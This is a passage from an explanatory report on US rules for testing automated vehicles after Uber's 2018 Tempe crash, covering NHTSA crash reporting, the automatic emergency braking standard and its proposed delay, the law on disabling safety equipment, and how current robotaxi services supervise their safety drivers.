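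Part of the explanation is that NHTSA has traditionally regulated vehicles while the states have regulated drivers. Sumwalt pointed out that a test car does not fit this division well, because it may be unclear whether the computer or the person is in control.

In 2019, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt criticized Arizona for having no safety-focused approval process for testing at the time of the crash and for failing to develop one afterwards. In 2021 the state turned the governor's testing orders into a statute, which still required a written statement only for cars with no human driver. That requirement would not have applied to Uber's car in Tempe, which had a backup driver.

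The main federal change since the crash is NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems and the more advanced kinds of driver assistance. Before the order, the agency often learned of such crashes from the news, the police or companies that chose to tell it. NHTSA narrowed the order in June 2025 to focus on the crashes most likely to need its attention. From then until the end of the year, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems. NHTSA says its follow-up with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls by July 2026.

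These reports can reveal a pattern before somebody dies. If the order had existed in 2017, NHTSA would probably have known about at least some of the 37 incidents that Uber disclosed only after Herzberg's death. But a crash-reporting system does not cover the thousands of uneventful trips that Uber's cars made with City Safety off and the passenger seat empty.

The public also sees less crash information than NHTSA does. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports the order but objects that companies may redact potentially critical details.

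Rules for the driving software itself are at an early stage. NHTSA announced on 10 March 2026 that it had begun work on performance requirements for automated driving systems. In June the United States voted for a global regulation that includes a safety management system and a "safety case", a developer's structured argument that its system is safe enough. This is close to what the NTSB wanted from Uber. The vote does not by itself change American law, so NHTSA would still have to write its own rule. A standard for finished systems might also do little about prototypes, which cannot yet perform as they should.

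### Emergency braking becomes compulsory

Factory-fitted emergency braking has become normal without being legally required. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), 20 manufacturers have met a voluntary commitment to fit it to nearly all the vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States.

In 2024 NHTSA issued Standard No. 127, which will require automatic emergency braking in new light vehicles. The text in force, published in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR) as *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, applies to vehicles built on or after 1 September 2029. Small manufacturers have an extra year.

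The standard goes further than Volvo's specification did in 2017. The warning and the braking must both work for pedestrians at up to 45.3 mph, a range that includes the speed of Uber's car, which was just above City Safety's limit. A car that meets the standard must also avoid touching the dummy in the prescribed tests, not just slow down. Some of these tests take place at no more than 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon, whereas Herzberg's path had streetlights.

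The standard also covers false alarms, which were Uber's reason for restricting its own software. Radar can mistake the steel plates that cover trenches during roadworks for obstacles, so in one test the car drives over such a plate. The system must not add 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking. Because the car must also brake hard for pedestrians, carmakers cannot meet the standard by weakening that braking to prevent false alarms.

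On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking standard by two years, to September 2031 for large manufacturers and 2032 for small ones. It said that in preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It also asked for evidence on the dangers of unexpected braking. Despite its title, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces a proposal on which the public can still comment, so the 2029 deadline stands for now.

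Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary in a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). The group found the proposal especially confounding when the government was trying to speed up the arrival of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking. NHTSA's test results are a reason to give carmakers time, but the announcement includes no figures from the tests, so it is hard to judge whether two years is the right amount.

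### Can a developer still switch it off?

For now, a developer can still switch off a car's emergency braking, as Uber did. Federal law forbids some companies to disable safety equipment, but the ban in the U.S. Code's *Making safety devices and elements inoperative* (2023) covers only equipment installed to comply with a safety standard, such as airbags. Until Standard No. 127 takes effect, emergency braking is voluntary equipment, as City Safety was in 2018, so disabling it would not break this law.

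The legal position should change for cars built after the compliance date but not for older ones, so a developer could keep testing with a 2028 model for years.

Even for newer cars, the ban applies only to manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses, not to ordinary owners. Volvo would clearly be covered if it knowingly helped disable the braking. Uber would have had a weaker case for exemption than most owners, because it was building a driving system into the cars and could arguably count as a manufacturer of vehicle equipment. SEMA News, published by a trade group for car accessory makers, reports that NHTSA also expects firms that alter vehicles to avoid causing a breach of the new standard.

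The ban has a narrow exception that allows a company to use a vehicle with disabled equipment for "testing or a similar purpose during maintenance or repair". This covers a mechanic test-driving a car around the block, but it would be hard to apply to a fleet driving through Tempe every night to improve its software.

The standard itself contains an exception that is more useful to developers. It generally bars manufacturers from providing a control that turns emergency braking off or weakens it below the required performance. But they may allow deactivation when, for example, the driver selects a towing mode, or when another system in the vehicle is active and "will have a negative ancillary impact" on emergency braking.

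This wording fits one of Uber's two reasons for switching off City Safety better than the other. Radar interference could have impaired City Safety, which sounds like a negative impact on emergency braking. The other reason was a conflict over the brakes, partly that City Safety could interrupt manoeuvres by Uber's software. The exception protects emergency braking from other systems, and does not obviously let a company turn it off because it interferes with another system.

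On a generous reading, a developer could add its own radars and then use the interference they cause to justify the shutdown. NHTSA could reject this reading, particularly where moving the radars to another frequency would solve the problem, as it did for Uber. The exception does not mention automated driving systems, so a developer would take a risk by relying on it.

Federal law also lets established carmakers put vehicles that do not meet the standards on the road solely for testing or evaluation, provided they agree not to sell them afterwards. The exception covers only companies that were already making and distributing vehicles for the American market when Congress passed it in 2015. Volvo was one, but Uber ATG, which Uber founded that year to develop driving software, was not. After 2029, an established carmaker could therefore probably test a prototype without compliant emergency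 braking, while a newer company would have to ask NHTSA for an exemption.

Congress may change both laws. *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (Bilirakis, 2026), a House proposal, has one section on testing and another on making equipment inoperative.

### People in the car in 2025 and 2026

Federal rules also let developers decide how to supervise a backup driver. Under NHTSA's guidance, as Sumwalt quoted it in 2019, companies were "encouraged to consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to monitor the driver's engagement. The NTSB has since noted that no performance standard exists for driver-monitoring systems, even in ordinary cars with partial automation. A developer can install a camera that checks the driver's gaze, as Uber did after the crash, but no official rule sets how long the driver may look away from the road or who must receive the alert.

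Waymo, which runs the largest American driverless taxi service, published its own framework in 2022 for preventing, detecting and responding to fatigue in the people who supervise its test cars. As far as the NTSB could tell, fatigue did not impair Vasquez, but Uber's ten-hour night shifts would have been hard to defend under any such policy.

Uber is offering self-driving rides again, now in other companies' cars. In December 2025 it began offering rides in Dallas in self-driving Hyundai Ioniq 5s from Avride, an Austin-based developer. The service covered nine square miles of the city centre and started with a safety driver in each car. The driver can steer and brake, as Vasquez could. Hyundai sells the Ioniq 5 with its own emergency braking, but no federal rule requires Avride or Uber to tell the public whether it stays on while Avride's software drives.

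In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride's crashes in Texas. By mid-August, its records listed 80 crashes involving Avride cars that were driving themselves. That is a large number for a fleet that had reached about 200 cars in April, but like Uber's list of 37, it means little without the mileage and the cause of each crash. The crashes do suggest that a person behind the wheel is still not enough to prevent them.

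Tesla gave its supervisors less control. When it opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in the front passenger seat and could tell the car to stop, but had no steering wheel or brake pedal within easy reach. Uber's two-person crews had also included someone behind the wheel. An employee in the passenger seat may notice that the car is about to pass a stopped school bus, but has little chance of doing better than the software in the last two seconds before a collision. Tesla's cars also have automatic emergency braking, but it relies on the same cameras as the driving software. Even if it stays active, it offers less independent protection than City Safety could have given Uber, because a problem that blinds the cameras affects both systems.

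A vehicle's maker can influence how a self-driving company operates it. In spring 2025, Aurora, which had bought Uber ATG, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in trucks with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks it put an observer back in that seat because Paccar, which built the trucks, had asked for one, citing prototype parts in the vehicle. Aurora said that its software was still responsible for all of the driving and that the observer was not needed for safety. If so, the observer was not a backup driver as Vasquez had been, and the truck's automated systems had to protect it in an emergency. But Paccar had used its leverage as the manufacturer, which Volvo apparently did not do before the Tempe crash.

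A fully driverless car has nobody aboard to make an emergency stop, and the remote staff who help stuck cars do not watch every vehicle, ready to brake. Its automatic systems therefore have to correct for each other's errors. Waymo's 2021 safety report describes separate collision-avoidance systems that scan the road just ahead of and behind the car and can slow or stop it if the main system misses something. Volvo's City Safety could have provided this backup in Tempe, at least for the road ahead. Waymo added its backup voluntarily, and federal law in 2026 does not require a driverless car to have one.
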